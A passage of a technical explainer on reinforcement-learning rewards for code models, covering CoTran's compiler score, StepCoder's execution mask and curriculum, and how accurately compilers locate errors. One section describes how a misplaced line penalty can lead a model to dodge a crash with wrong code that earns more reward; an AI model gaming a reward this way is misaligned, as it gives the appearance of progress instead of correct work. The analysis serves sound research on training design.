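|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, compiles | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 tokens, first error at token 80 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 100 tokens, first error at token 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 tokens, compiles | 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10-token dummy program, compiles | 2 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

The dummy program scores far below even a full-length program that fails at token 10. But the length factor also penalises correct programs that are short. A correct translation of 60 tokens scores 0.56, less than a 100-token program that fails at token 80. Such differences in length are likely, because the two programs in a pair solve the same problem but are not translations of each other. A training problem can have up to 25 pairs.

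CoTran takes the error positions from the standard compiler for Java and from Pylint for Python. In the example from the first section, Pylint reports no error once the missing colon on line 6 is restored, so the function would get the full +2 if the reference had the same length, despite its three remaining faults.

### What the compiler score adds to translation

Jana and colleagues tested on 1,746 programs, with one translation each. In the table, "correct" means the translation passes the human-written tests, which CoTran never sees in training. The rows for the compiler score in the supervised loss come from the appendix to the full version of *CoTran* (2023). All figures are percentages.

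| System | Java to Python: correct | compiles | Python to Java: correct | compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-base, supervised | 40.95 | 92.84 | 33.79 | 68.84 |
| PPOCoder | 44.27 | 93.47 | 37.11 | 59.62 |
| CoTran without feedback | 44.52 | 96.12 | 40.41 | 73.63 |
| compiler score added to the supervised loss (three runs) | 44.52–46.33 | 96.35–97.08 | 39.95–40.64 | 73.57–74.89 |
| compiler score as reward | 47.02 | 96.56 | 42.78 | 74.80 |
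| the same, alternating with supervised training | 49.83 | 96.79 | 45.93 | 75.77 |
| the same, plus automatically generated tests | 53.89 | 97.14 | 48.68 | 76.98 |

The paper reports gains over CodeT5-base, for example 8.99 points in correctness for Python to Java when the compiler score is the only reward. However, 6.62 of those points come from CoTran's tokenizer, which keeps the keywords and operators of both languages whole. Compared with CoTran without feedback, the compiler reward adds 2.4 points for Python to Java and 2.5 for Java to Python.

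The three runs with the compiler score in the supervised loss give an idea of how much of this is chance. The score comes from an external tool and has no gradient, so adding it to the loss has no effect on the learning, as Jana and colleagues acknowledge. Including it only scales down the ordinary loss, and their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels such scaling. These runs should therefore behave almost like repeats of the baseline, yet their correctness for Java to Python varies by 1.8 points. The compiler reward beats the best of them on correctness by 0.7 points for Java to Python and by 2.1 points for Python to Java. On compile rates, which the reward targets directly, it doesn't beat the best of them in either direction.

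Alternating with supervised training gives clearer gains in correctness: 5.3 and 5.5 points over the baseline, or about 93 and 96 programs. However, the table has no run with the same additional supervised rounds and no compiler reward. Only about 12 and 37 more translations compile, so a higher compile rate can't explain most of the newly correct ones. Jana and colleagues suggest that learning to write compilable code also improves correctness. The length factor could also contribute, since it rewards translations close to the reference in size.

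### Graded against yes/no

Jana and colleagues argue that a model learns better from a graded reward than from a yes/no one because the graded reward distinguishes between failures. Their main evidence is a comparison with PPOCoder, whose reward combines a yes/no compile signal with measures of similarity to the reference. For Python to Java, the best CoTran system beats PPOCoder by 11.57 points in correctness and 17.36 points in compile rate. But CoTran without any feedback already beats PPOCoder by 3.3 and 14.0 points, and the best system also learns from generated tests. They did not train CoTran on a yes/no compile reward, which would have been the direct comparison.

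The CoTran paper also plots both kinds of reward for a Java program cut off at different lengths. The yes/no signal stays flat for most of the range, while CoTran's score rises steadily as the program nears its full length. The rise comes mostly from the length factor. A truncated program usually has its first error at the very end, so the position score *c* is close to 1 at any length. For a 100-token reference, a 40-token fragment scores about 0.06 and an 80-token fragment about 0.72, although *c* is 0.98 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

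### Does a late first error mean a nearly correct program?

The position score assumes that a program whose first error comes near the end has few other errors and is close to compiling. *CoTran* gives some evidence for this. In Java translations by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 2023), the first error came on average 31% of the way through, and there were about 11 errors per program. For CodeT5-base, the figures were 98% and 0.95.

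Whether such a program is also nearly *correct* is another matter. The same paper reports the average position of the first error for each system, as a percentage of the program's length. These are the figures for Python to Java:

| System | Average position of first error | Compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 99.51 | 96.79 | 0.74 |
| CodeT5-base | 98.02 | 68.84 | 33.79 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 97.60 | 52.00 | 20.50 |
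| CoTran, compiler score and supervised training | 96.89 | 75.77 | 45.93 |
| CoTran without feedback | 92.16 | 73.63 | 40.41 |
| ChatGPT | 30.86 | 24.97 | 21.65 |

CodeBERT has the best first-error position and the best compile rate, but only 13 of its 1,746 translations are correct. Since nearly all of them compile, this result is more informative about the +2 for compiling than about the scale below it. The step from CodeT5-base to CoTran without feedback tests the scale better. The first error came almost six points earlier in the program, yet the compile rate and correctness both went up. ChatGPT's early errors are just as misleading, because 87% of its programs that compiled were correct, against 61% for the CoTran system in the table. These are averages over systems. A correlation across individual programs would be stronger evidence, but Jana and colleagues do not report one.

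The score can be far too low or too high for an individual program. A 100-token program that is correct except for a missing semicolon at token 5 scores 0.05, while one that computes the wrong thing throughout and uses an undeclared variable at token 95 scores 0.94. Fixing an error can also lower the score. Java's compiler normally parses the whole file before it checks types, so a syntax error at token 80 can hide a type error at token 10. Repairing the syntax error would then lower the score from 0.79 to 0.10.

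Some newer rewards avoid this by grading a failure by the stage the program reaches. In *RLPF* (2026), an answer without a program gets −0.05, a compile error 0, a crash 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.10. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a crash, 0.6 for printing anything, and the rest in proportion to the tests it passes. On both scales, repairing a compile error never lowers the score. The small steps in *RLPF* can still have a large effect, because standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If half of a group's programs fail to compile and the other half give wrong answers, their weights are −1 and +1, as they would be with rewards of 0 and 1.

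Both scales require running the program. Where tests exist, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, also recommends basing the reward on running them. In *RLSF* (2024), Jha, Jana and colleagues, three of whom had worked on CoTran, also look beyond the first error. They give each token its own reward, based on every line in which the C++ compiler finds an error and on the share of tests the program passes. They trained small models to turn line-by-line descriptions of contest solutions into C++. For Google's two-billion-parameter CodeGemma, they report gains of 52.64% in compile rate and 31.43% in correctness over supervised training. Because the reward includes test results, these gains don't show how much the compiler's line reports contributed.

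## What does StepCoder gain by ignoring code that no test ran?

RLTF, RLCF and CoTran all use the position of an error that a tool reports, but StepCoder, the 2024 system by Dou and colleagues, uses only the four-level score as its "compiler feedback". It also records which code the tests ran and leaves the rest out of the loss. It combines this execution mask with a curriculum in which the model first completes a nearly finished correct program and later writes more and more of it.

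### Starting near the end of a solution

The curriculum addresses a shortage of correct programs to learn from. A program with many conditional statements usually passes its tests only if every conditional is right, so each additional one makes a correct sample less likely. If a model gets each conditional right 70% of the time and makes no other mistakes, only 4% of its attempts at a program with nine conditionals will be correct. StepCoder draws 16 programs per problem, and at that rate about half of such groups would contain no correct program.

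A model that starts from most of a reference solution has far fewer chances to go wrong. If a solution has *E* conditional statements, StepCoder divides the training on that problem into √*E* stages, rounded up. From one stage to the next, the starting point moves back by *E* divided by the number of stages, again rounded up. Nine conditionals therefore give three stages with a stride of three:

| Stage | The model receives | It writes | Chance per program | Chance of a success in 16 |
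|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the task and the solution up to the seventh conditional | the last three conditionals | 34% | over 99% |
| 2 | the task and the solution up to the fourth conditional | the last six | 12% | 87% |
| 3 | the task only | the whole program | 4% | 48% |

The percentages are calculated from the assumed 70%, not measured. The square root keeps the schedule short, since 25 conditionals take only five stages. A solution with one conditional has a single stage, the whole program, so it gets no curriculum.

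Each problem moves through its stages at its own pace. StepCoder keeps a running average of how often the model's completions earn +1. Once the average passes a threshold, StepCoder moves the starting point back and resets the average to zero. The printed algorithm computes the next stage as the *smaller* of zero and the current stage number minus one, which would jump from the first stage in the table straight to the last. This is probably a misprint for "larger", because the text describes a gradual move.

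The loss also excludes the reference code at the start of each program, because the model wrote only the continuation.

The method needs a correct reference solution for every problem, but some solutions in APPS were missing or did not run, and some expected outputs were wrong. Dou and colleagues removed or repaired these cases by running the tests and checking problems by hand. The resulting dataset, APPS+, has 7,456 problems, with solutions of about 22 lines and an average of three tests per problem. With so few tests, a wrong program can get a reward of +1 more easily, and more of the code is likely to go unrun.

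### What the execution mask removes

Dou and colleagues illustrate the mask with a reference solution from APPS, which fills a table of numbers row by row and compares the signs in its first column. One test input runs 75% of its code. The rest sits in branches that this input doesn't reach. If a model had written this program, the mask would set the weight of the remaining quarter to zero. With *m*_t equal to 1 for a token that ran and 0 for one that didn't, the loss becomes:

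$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,A_t \,\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x)$$

The 75% figure comes from one solution and one input. Dou and colleagues don't report an average for the programs their model wrote in training, so it isn't clear how many tokens the mask usually removed.

When a program doesn't compile, none of its code runs, so the algorithm, taken literally, sets every *m*_t to zero. The program gets −1, the lowest reward on the scale, but no token receives it, so the model learns nothing directly from its compile errors. Dou and colleagues don't discuss this. Their code may make an exception, which would be sensible because the whole text of a program determines whether it compiles.

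Other training software treats an empty mask as a fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends a check that stops the run if no tokens count toward the loss. *SWE-MeM* (2026), a method for coding agents, averages the loss over the tokens left after masking, so an empty mask would cause a division by zero. Anyone who reimplements StepCoder has to decide how to handle programs whose mask is empty.

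### Is code that never ran irrelevant to the reward?

The argument for the mask is that unexecuted code cannot have affected the reward. This is nearly true for a finished program, because replacing an unreached branch with other valid code normally does not change the test results. Python has some exceptions. A syntax error in an unreached branch stops the whole program from running. An assignment there makes the variable local to the entire function, so an earlier line that reads a global variable of the same name will crash. A `yield` on an unreached line turns the function into a generator, so calling it no longer returns an ordinary value.

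Whether an unreached token deserves credit or blame is a harder question. Take a version of the earlier example that tries to handle the case in which nobody passes:

```
 1  def mean_passing(scores, mark):
 2      total = 0
 3      count = 0
 4      for score in scores:
 5          if score >= mark:
 6              total = total + score
 7              count = count + 1
 8      if count < 0:
 9          return 0
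10      return total / count
```

The condition on line 8 should be `count == 0`. A count is never negative, so no input can reach line 9. Suppose one test has the scores 50 and 70 and another has the single score 40, both with mark 50. The first passes. The second crashes on line 10 with a division by zero, and the program earns −0.6.

Here the mask helps somewhat by removing line 9, which is correct and shouldn't be penalized. However, the other nine lines all ran, so the mask can't separate line 8, which contains the only mistake, from the correct loop above it.

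If line 9 were wrong, for example `return "none"`, the mask would exclude it too. The model would get no signal about that mistake until it wrote the condition correctly and line 9 ran and failed the test. Likewise, when a program passes all its tests, any branch that they didn't reach gets no share of the +1. This is reasonable, because nobody has checked that branch, but the model then gets no direct training on the unusual cases that three tests tend to miss.

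A further objection is that a language model chooses each token based on all earlier ones, including those that will never run. In the example, the branch for the empty case just before line 10 probably made the model more likely to write an unguarded division on line 10. Without that branch, it might have put a guard in the division itself. Line 9 therefore probably contributed to the crash, although it never ran. Dropping a token from the loss leaves the training signal undistorted only if the choice of that token doesn't affect the expected reward, and code in an unreached branch can affect it by influencing the code that follows.

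Ignoring unexecuted code causes this distortion, but it also makes the loss less noisy, because fewer tokens get a reward that has little to do with them. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the trained models perform.

### What each part added

Dou and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek-Coder model as in their rerun of RLTF, using both parts of StepCoder, each part alone, and plain PPO. The table shows pass@1 on APPS+ in percent. The overall scores are consistent with a test set of 700 introductory, 1,000 interview-level and 140 competition problems, and the last column uses those counts to convert the overall scores to numbers of problems.

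| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 584 |
| execution mask only | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 | 638 |
| curriculum only | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 654 |
| both (StepCoder) | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 | 665 |

Masking the code that no test ran adds 2.9 points to plain PPO, or about 54 problems. On top of the curriculum, the mask adds 0.6 points, or about 11 problems: nine introductory, two interview-level and none at competition level. The curriculum adds more in both cases, 3.8 points alone and 1.5 on top of the mask. Together they add 4.4 points, less than the 6.7 points their separate gains sum to.

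Some overlap is expected because, in the early stages of the curriculum, most of the program is reference code that already stays out of the loss, which leaves the mask less to remove. Chance could also explain the small difference. Dou and colleagues report one run of each kind, and 0.6 points is well within the standard error of about 1.1 points for a single score. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 2.9 points, but they also rest on one run.

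The mask helps most on introductory problems, where it adds 5.0 points, compared with 1.6 at interview level and 2.1 at competition level. This doesn't fit the explanation for the mask very well. Solutions to harder problems tend to have more branches, and so more code that a test can miss. If the mask works by ignoring that code, it should help most on those problems. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the model solves few hard problems under any method and has little room to show a gain there.

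StepCoder lacks a control that masks the same number of tokens at random. *CODEBLOCK* (2026) includes such a control for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the loss can also skip tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a random 7% or so of the tokens averaged 52.9% over six code benchmarks, compared with 52.7% when trained on all tokens. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, but this result shows that skipping tokens can be harmless or even slightly useful when they are chosen at random.

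StepCoder's advantage is smaller on other benchmarks. It scored 78.7% on HumanEval, one problem more than plain PPO, and 67.0% on MBPP, two points more. Dou and colleagues tested only the full system on these two benchmarks, so we can't tell what the mask contributes there. Ordinary fine-tuning on the APPS+ solutions did much worse, with 55.5% on HumanEval and 54.8% on MBPP. Most of its failures were incorrect programs, and only a few came from a wrong function name. Reinforcement learning on the same problems did not hurt performance in this way.

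The "StepCoder-mask" baseline of Kumar and colleagues doesn't isolate the mask either, because its scores are those of the full system, curriculum included.

### When nearly everything runs

In short programs, the mask often has very little to remove. Kumar and colleagues go further and object that it cannot help with any program that runs to the end, because all of its tokens have then run, but such a program can still skip a branch, as in the 75% example. In one of their examples, the model wrote `>=` instead of `>` in a function for the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. On the input 1, 3, 3, 5, the function returns 4 instead of 3. Only the `return 0` for an empty list doesn't run, so an execution mask would drop that line and treat the faulty comparison the same as the loops around it.

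Kumar and colleagues find where a program first departs from a correct solution by running the two side by side and comparing their variables at each step. In the example, the runs first differ at the comparison of the two 3s. A second language model matches up the two runs and picks out the code responsible for the difference.

Penalising the last point of difference instead of the first lowered the HumanEval score from 82.1% to 80.2% and the MBPP score from 68.9% to 67.5%. Putting the weight on a randomly chosen part of the executed code gave 67.1% on MBPP, slightly below the 67.4% from spreading the weight evenly. The method needs a reference solution with a similar structure so that the two runs can be compared step by step.

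Weighting tokens by an estimate of their importance has also failed to improve results on code. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) gives more weight to spans whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's output. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the best score with this weighting was 53.7%, against 54.2% without it, and the differences were mostly within noise. *Beyond Uniform Credit* suggests that no single span stands out because a correct program needs its control flow, variables and return statements all to be right. The method also looked for spans that contain equations and calculations, which suits mathematics better than code.

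### Masks based on dependence or on tool errors

An execution mask uses whether code ran as a rough substitute for whether the result depended on it. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses dependence directly, for programs in Verilog, a language that describes circuits. A Verilog module can have several output signals, often computed by independent code, so it may compute one output correctly and another wrongly.

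The method feeds random inputs to a generated module and a reference module and compares them one output at a time. An output counts as correct only if it matches on every input. The method then finds pairs of generated modules in which the same output is correct in one and wrong in the other. The first module can be used even if its other outputs are wrong. The method uses the syntax tree to trace which parts of each module that output depends on. Training raises the probability of those parts in the first module and lowers it in the second, and the loss excludes all other code.

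The resulting model has seven billion parameters and solved 62.6% of the problems in the circuit benchmark RTLLM at pass@1, about as many as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. That result reflects the whole system, including its supervised training on 135,000 modules. The same idea would be harder to apply in Python, because statements run in sequence and a variable's value often depends on most of the code before it.

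*SWE-MeM* applies masks to coding agents, which call tools over many steps to complete a task. When a run succeeds, it leaves steps with invalid tool calls, such as those with the wrong format or arguments, out of the loss so that the reward doesn't reinforce them. This mask removes code or commands that were tried and rejected, unlike StepCoder's, which removes code that no test ran.

### Later versions of the curriculum

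The curriculum accounts for more of StepCoder's gain than ignoring unexecuted code does, and several 2026 methods use a similar approach. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the model the first part of a saved attempt and has it continue. For coding agents, it reruns the saved steps in the same environment to rebuild the files and tool outputs at that point. As in StepCoder, the loss excludes the replayed part, which would otherwise receive credit or blame for the new continuation.

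*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) also moves the starting point backwards through successful reference runs until it reaches the beginning of the task. A second phase then starts from points in the model's own runs, which covers situations that never occur in the references, such as recovering from an unusual early decision. StepCoder has no such phase, although the model writes everything itself in the last stage.

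Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, gave similar help to diffusion models, which fill in a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. During training, the model gets part of the reference solution and has to fill in the rest. The best version revealed about half of the solution in complete syntactic units, such as whole statements. With a reward based on Pylint's score, this raised the share of problems solved from 67.1% to 68.9% on HumanEval and from 15.5% to 16.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. The share stayed at 61.7% on MBPP. A problem counted as solved only if all three sampled programs passed. In a training run without such hints, the test-based reward stayed near zero throughout. StepCoder's curriculum was meant to relieve this shortage of successful programs.

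## Is the line a tool reports the line that is wrong?

A reward based on an error's reported position works only if that position is right. But a tool reports where it detected a conflict between two parts of the program, and the mistake may be in the other part.

### Three reports that miss the mistake

A missing bracket is the simplest case. This Java program follows an example by Santos, Campbell and colleagues in *Syntax and Sensibility*:

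```
1  public class Report {
2      public static void main(String[] args) {
3          if (args.length == 0)
4              System.out.println("no scores");
5              System.exit(1);
6          }
7          System.out.println("ready");
8      }
9  }
```

Line 3 should end with an opening brace. Without it, the brace on line 6 closes the method instead of the `if` block, and line 7 falls directly in the class body, where Java allows declarations but not ordinary statements. The Java 8 compiler reports two errors on line 7 and one on line 9, where a closing brace is left over, but no message mentions line 3.

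The second case comes from Jain and colleagues, who discuss a Java program that calls `append` on a variable whose type has no such method. Suppose the variable is a `String`:

```
1  String content = "";
2  for (int value : codes) {
3      content.append((char) value);
4  }
5  return content.toUpperCase();
```

The compiler reports line 3. One repair replaces the `append` call with `content += (char) value`. Another declares `content` as a `StringBuilder`, a type for text that a program extends piece by piece, which does have `append`. Line 5 uses `toUpperCase`, which `String` has and `StringBuilder` lacks, so here the call is wrong. If line 5 were `return content.reverse().toString()`, the declaration would be wrong, because `String` has no `reverse`. The compiler would still report its first error on line 3. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's location is imperfect for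 this reason.

Runtime errors have the same problem. This Python function should return the largest increase between neighbouring numbers:

```
1  def largest_rise(xs):
2      best = 0
3      for i in range(len(xs)):
4          rise = xs[i + 1] - xs[i]
5          best = max(best, rise)
6      return best
```

On the last pass through the loop, `i + 1` is one past the end of the list, so Python reports an `IndexError` on line 4. Line 4 is correct, but the loop on line 3 should stop one step earlier, at `len(xs) - 1`.

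### What a parser guarantees

Parsing theory does give a guarantee about where a syntax error appears. The two standard families of parsers, LL and LR, read a program from left to right and never move past a token unless some valid program begins with everything read so far. They therefore stop at the first token that makes a valid program impossible. If *L* is the set of syntactically valid programs, *u* the text before the reported token and *t* that token, then:

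$$\text{there is a } v \text{ with } uv \in L, \quad\text{but no } v \text{ with } u\,t\,v \in L$$

The valid-prefix property means that the text before the reported error can always be completed into a syntactically valid program. Parser generators such as yacc merge some of the parser's states to make its tables smaller. The resulting parser may regroup earlier tokens before it stops, but it still doesn't read past the faulty one. This regrouping can lose context that is useful for repair, so the error recovery in *LR(1) Parser Generation System* (2010) depends on the full, unmerged tables.

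In the Java program above, the parser stops at the opening parenthesis after `println` on line 7. The text before it could still have begun a valid program, because `System.out.println` could be a type name followed by a field name. The parser therefore reports the error as early as the guarantee allows, but four lines after the mistake.

The guarantee is therefore only that *some* valid program begins with the earlier text, not that the programmer intended that text. Here the intended program begins differently, because an `if` without braces covers only the next statement, and so any valid program that begins with lines 1 to 6 always exits at line 5. Fixing the error requires changing at least one token up to and including the reported one, or inserting a new one before it. RLCF relies on this when it cuts a program at its first error.

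The reported line matches the faulty line only for the first syntax error. To find more errors, the parser has to guess how to continue, and a wrong guess produces further error messages. Campbell, Hindle and Amaral note that one stray semicolon or brace can cause errors throughout a file. The same happens in model-written code. *COBOLAssist* (2026), a study of COBOL written by language models, describes a program that declares the same section on lines 24 and 35 and gets a syntax error on line 41. It also finds that a statement without its closing keyword can make the compiler misread the lines that follow.

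Many real compilers use parsers outside these two families, including Java's hand-written parser and the kind Python has used since version 3.9. These parsers usually report the first syntax error at the same token, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Sometimes they report a more useful location. Since version 3.10, Python reports many unclosed brackets at the opening bracket instead of where parsing failed.

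### Why type checking offers less

Ordinary type checking has no counterpart to the valid-prefix property, partly because later code can remove a conflict. In Java or Rust, a function can call one defined later in the file, so a call to an unknown function is not yet an error while the model is still writing. If the model never writes the definition, the compiler reports the call, even though the call may be what a good programmer would have written.

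Rust's rules about references separate the reported line from the mistake in a different way. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a function keeps a reference to a message's header (line 2), deletes the header from the message (line 3) and then reads the reference (line 4). Rust forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use. For this kind of conflict, the compiler puts its main marker on the deletion, but lines 1 to 3 are fine as long as nothing reads the reference afterwards. Line 4 makes the conflict unavoidable, and the fix is to copy the header on line 2.

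The reported line also depends on the order in which a checker visits the code, especially in languages such as OCaml and Haskell, where the compiler infers most types without annotations. *Learning to Blame* (Seidel, Sibghat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student's OCaml function that adds up a list but returns the empty list `[]` instead of 0 when the list is empty. The compiler infers from `[]` that the function returns a list, and then reports the later line that adds its result to a number. The type rules alone can't identify `[]` as the mistake, because changing the `+` to a list operator would also satisfy them.

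For rich type systems, no algorithm can decide for every unfinished program whether it can still be completed. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a partial check for Rust. Their tool keeps the code written so far, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, closes the open blocks and runs the ordinary compiler on the result. It ignores errors that later code could still fix. For a small Rust-like language, they proved that the method never rejects code that can still be completed and, at the end of a statement, never accepts code that can't. For Rust itself, they give only informal arguments.

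### How often the reported location is right

Most measurements come from students' programs. Researchers take a program that doesn't compile, find a later version that does, and treat the part that changed as the true location of the error.

| Source | Programs | True location | Reported location correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidel and colleagues | 5,077 OCaml programs by students | expression the student changed | 44% |
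| *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* | 42 OCaml programs by students | judged by hand | 26% exact, 62% close |
| the same paper | 647 OCaml programs by students | region the student changed | 90% exact, 4% close |
| *Goanna* | 86 Haskell programs from online help requests | accepted answer | under 51% for the standard compiler |
| *MACER* | C programs by students, each fixed on one line | line that changed | about 80% |

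Seidel and colleagues recorded 102 students in two courses and left out pairs in which the student had rewritten most of the program. They also compared OCaml with tools that analyse all the type constraints together. Mycroft chose a correct location 40% of the time and SHErrLoc 56%. Their own system, NATE, which learned from earlier students' mistakes, reached 72%. As a baseline, they picked a random expression from the *type error slice*, the smallest set of expressions that together produce the conflict, and were right 30% of the time. With two random picks they were right 47% of the time, slightly more often than the OCaml compiler.

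The two OCaml results in *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2024) differ widely because of the labels. The students saw the compiler's message before changing their code, so they tended to edit the place it pointed to. In one common case, they had written several test cases with the wrong kind of number, and they changed the cases the compiler reported even when the mistake was elsewhere. The automatic method also kept only programs that the student fixed in the next version, which probably favours errors with accurate messages. Seidel and colleagues accepted fixes that came after several attempts, which may explain part of the gap between 44% and 90%. The hand-labelled sample avoids the bias but has only 42 programs, after the researchers dropped eight whose true error they couldn't agree on. "Close" in that sample means close enough for a beginner to understand the problem,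 which is too loose a standard for penalizing particular tokens.

*Goanna* (2024) probably has the opposite bias, toward harder programs, because its Haskell examples come from online requests for help, which people usually post when the compiler's message has failed them. GHC, the standard Haskell compiler, did worst of the tools compared. Helium, a compiler known for its error messages, fully matched the accepted answer in 51.2% of cases. *Goanna* also cites a study of more than 2,700 faulty Haskell programs in which only 35% of type errors had a single location as their cause, so a tool that reports one location cannot be completely right about the rest.

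The C figure is higher, perhaps partly because *MACER* (Chhatbar, Ahmed and Kar, 2020) used only pairs of programs that differ in one line. Two of the most frequent errors in those programs were an undeclared variable and a missing symbol after an expression, usually a semicolon. C programmers also write out their types, and annotations give the checker evidence of what the programmer intended, as Seidel and colleagues point out. Java and annotated Python therefore probably behave more like C than like OCaml.

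There is much less evidence for code written by language models. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that syntax errors made up about a third of the errors in its models' programs and that their messages clearly gave the faulty line. Messages about missing code were more ambiguous, probably because no existing line contains the fault. The paper gives no figure for how accurate the reported lines were.

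Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues come closest to measuring this. For 961 Rust files that didn't compile, written by seven recent models for two demanding tasks, they compared the first location the compiler reported with the point at which their tool first rejected the unfinished file. The median rejection came three lines after the reported location, and a quarter came exactly there. The average was 27.7 lines after it, because some files called functions or used names that they never defined. Such names accounted for 90.5% of the quarter of cases with the longest delays. These figures measure when a file became impossible to complete, but not whether the reported line contained the mistake.

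In the same experiments, the compiler reported 13.8 diagnostics on average for a finished file, compared with 5.5 when the tool stopped the model at the first error it could not recover from. The difference gives an idea of how many reports are side effects, so a reward that penalises every reported line, as in Jha and colleagues' system, probably penalises many lines that are wrong only because of an earlier one.

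### What a misplaced penalty teaches

When a tool reports the wrong line, a penalty on that line lowers the probability of correct tokens and does not target the cause. In `largest_rise`, RLTF would penalise line 4, because it assigns index errors to the reported line. If the function has 60 tokens and line 4 has 15 of them, each token on that line gets a weight of −1.2. The line penalty does not apply to the loop bound on line 3, so the loop bound's probability falls only through the penalties that cover the whole program.

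The penalty on line 4 still carries some information. Training lowers the probability of `xs[i + 1]` given everything before it, including the faulty bound, and after that bound `xs[i + 1]` does cause a crash, so the model can learn to work around its own mistake. It might check that `i + 1` is inside the list, which would be a good outcome. It might also write `xs[i] - xs[i - 1]`. In Python, `xs[-1]` is the last element, so this never crashes, but for the list 9, 2, 4 it returns 5 instead of 2. The line penalty disappears and the outcome reward rises from −0.6 to −0.3, although the program is no closer to correct.

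Syntax errors work similarly. A different token at the reported position would have kept the program valid, so a penalty there does teach the model something about syntax. In the missing-brace program, the alternative is to close the class after line 6, which produces a program that compiles but always exits. The model learns to make a wrong program compile, and may go on leaving out the brace.

A wrong penalty also affects other programs. One network computes all the probabilities, so making `xs[i + 1] - xs[i]` less likely after a bad bound probably makes it somewhat less likely after a good one. Correct programs that contain the expression raise its probability again. Random mistakes about location would largely cancel over many samples, but more samples don't remove a consistent bias. A missing brace repeatedly leads to a report on a later statement, and OCaml's fixed order of checking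 favours the same kinds of expression each time.

No experiment measures how much misplaced blame harms training. Kumar and colleagues found that a randomly placed penalty did about as well as one spread evenly, which suggests that misplaced blame mostly wastes the signal and does little lasting damage. But a compiler would repeat the same error each time, which random placement doesn't do.

### Ways to hedge the blame

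Three simple methods allow for a wrong line in the report. RLTF doesn't apply its line penalty to some kinds of error, RLCF also penalises all earlier tokens, by less the further back they are, and a third method penalises a window of lines around the reported one. The table applies the second and third to the examples above, using the version of the `append` program where the declaration is wrong. The weights assume RLCF's fading factor of 0.9405 per token, a critic that has learned nothing yet, and one token per symbol. RLCF doesn't use runtime errors, so its last entry is hypothetical.

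| Example | Reported line | Line with the mistake | Window of one line either side | Weight on the mistake with fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing brace | 7 | 3 | misses it | −0.26 |
| wrong type for `append` | 3 | 1 | misses it | −0.40 |
| loop bound | 4 | 3 | covers it | about −0.7 |

In all three programs, a penalty on the reported line alone misses the mistake. A fading penalty always reaches the mistake, but most of it falls elsewhere. In the missing-brace program, the place where the brace belongs gets less than 2% of the total penalty, and each of the harmless tokens after it gets more.

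In *MACER*'s figures for C programs, penalising a window that adds one line on each side of the reported line raises the share of programs in which the penalised lines include the faulty one from about 80% to between 87% and 90%. But over 100 such programs, it also raises the number of correct lines penalised from about 20 to more than 200. If the total penalty stays the same, each faulty line in a window also gets only about a third as much. The window therefore looks like a poor trade in C. It makes more sense for errors such as Python's index errors, where the cause is often just above the reported line.

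Leaving out certain error types avoids false blame but also loses some correct blame. It works well only if each type of message is consistently right or wrong about the location. Chhatbar and colleagues split the 148 kinds of error from the C compiler Clang into 1,016 kinds of repair, since one message can have several causes. For example, the same message can appear when a semicolon is missing in the header of a loop or at the end of one. Researchers could use pairs of faulty and repaired programs to measure how often each message gives the right line, and waive the penalty only for unreliable messages, instead of relying on a hand-made list such as RLTF's.

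For type errors, spreading the penalty over the slice is a better-founded compromise. No change outside the slice can resolve the conflict, so the penalty always covers some part of the cause. In the data of Seidel and colleagues, the average slice had ten expressions, of which the student later changed three, and restricting the search to the slice cut the number of candidates by a factor of seven. The single location OCaml reports is right more often than a random expression from the slice, but when it is wrong, the cause gets no penalty. Few compilers produce slices, so this would require an additional tool.

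NATE goes further by learning to locate errors. In 91% of cases, the student had changed at least one of the three expressions it ranked as most likely to be wrong. Campbell and colleagues used a language model of ordinary Java code to look for the most surprising token in a file with a syntax error. Santos and colleagues report that combining this with the compiler's location ranked the true position better than either alone. The code-writing model already assigns a probability to every token, so this check would take little extra computation. But it would miss mistakes that look natural. For example, `range(len(xs))` is one of the most common expressions in Python, and nothing about it is surprising until line 4.

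## How much of what makes a program wrong can these tools see?

A correct location helps only if a tool reports something in the first place. This Python file should return the three highest scores in a game:

```
1  """Rank the players of a game."""
2
3
4  def top_three(scores: list[int]) -> list[int]:
5      """Return the three highest scores, best first."""
6      return sorted(scores)[:3]
```

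Python's `sorted` puts the smallest number first, so for the scores 50, 90, 40 and 70, the function returns 40, 50 and 70 instead of 90, 70 and 50. The file parses, mypy accepts it, Pylint gives it ten out of ten, and no list of whole numbers makes it crash. Using `sorted(scores, reverse=True)` on line 6 fixes the bug.

If the task had asked for the three fastest times in a race, fastest first, line 6 would be correct. A compiler, type checker or linter checks a program against the rules of the language and general good coding practice, which are the same for both tasks, but correctness also depends on what the task asks for. Line 5 describes this in English, but Pylint checks only that the description exists.

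### False alarms and missed errors

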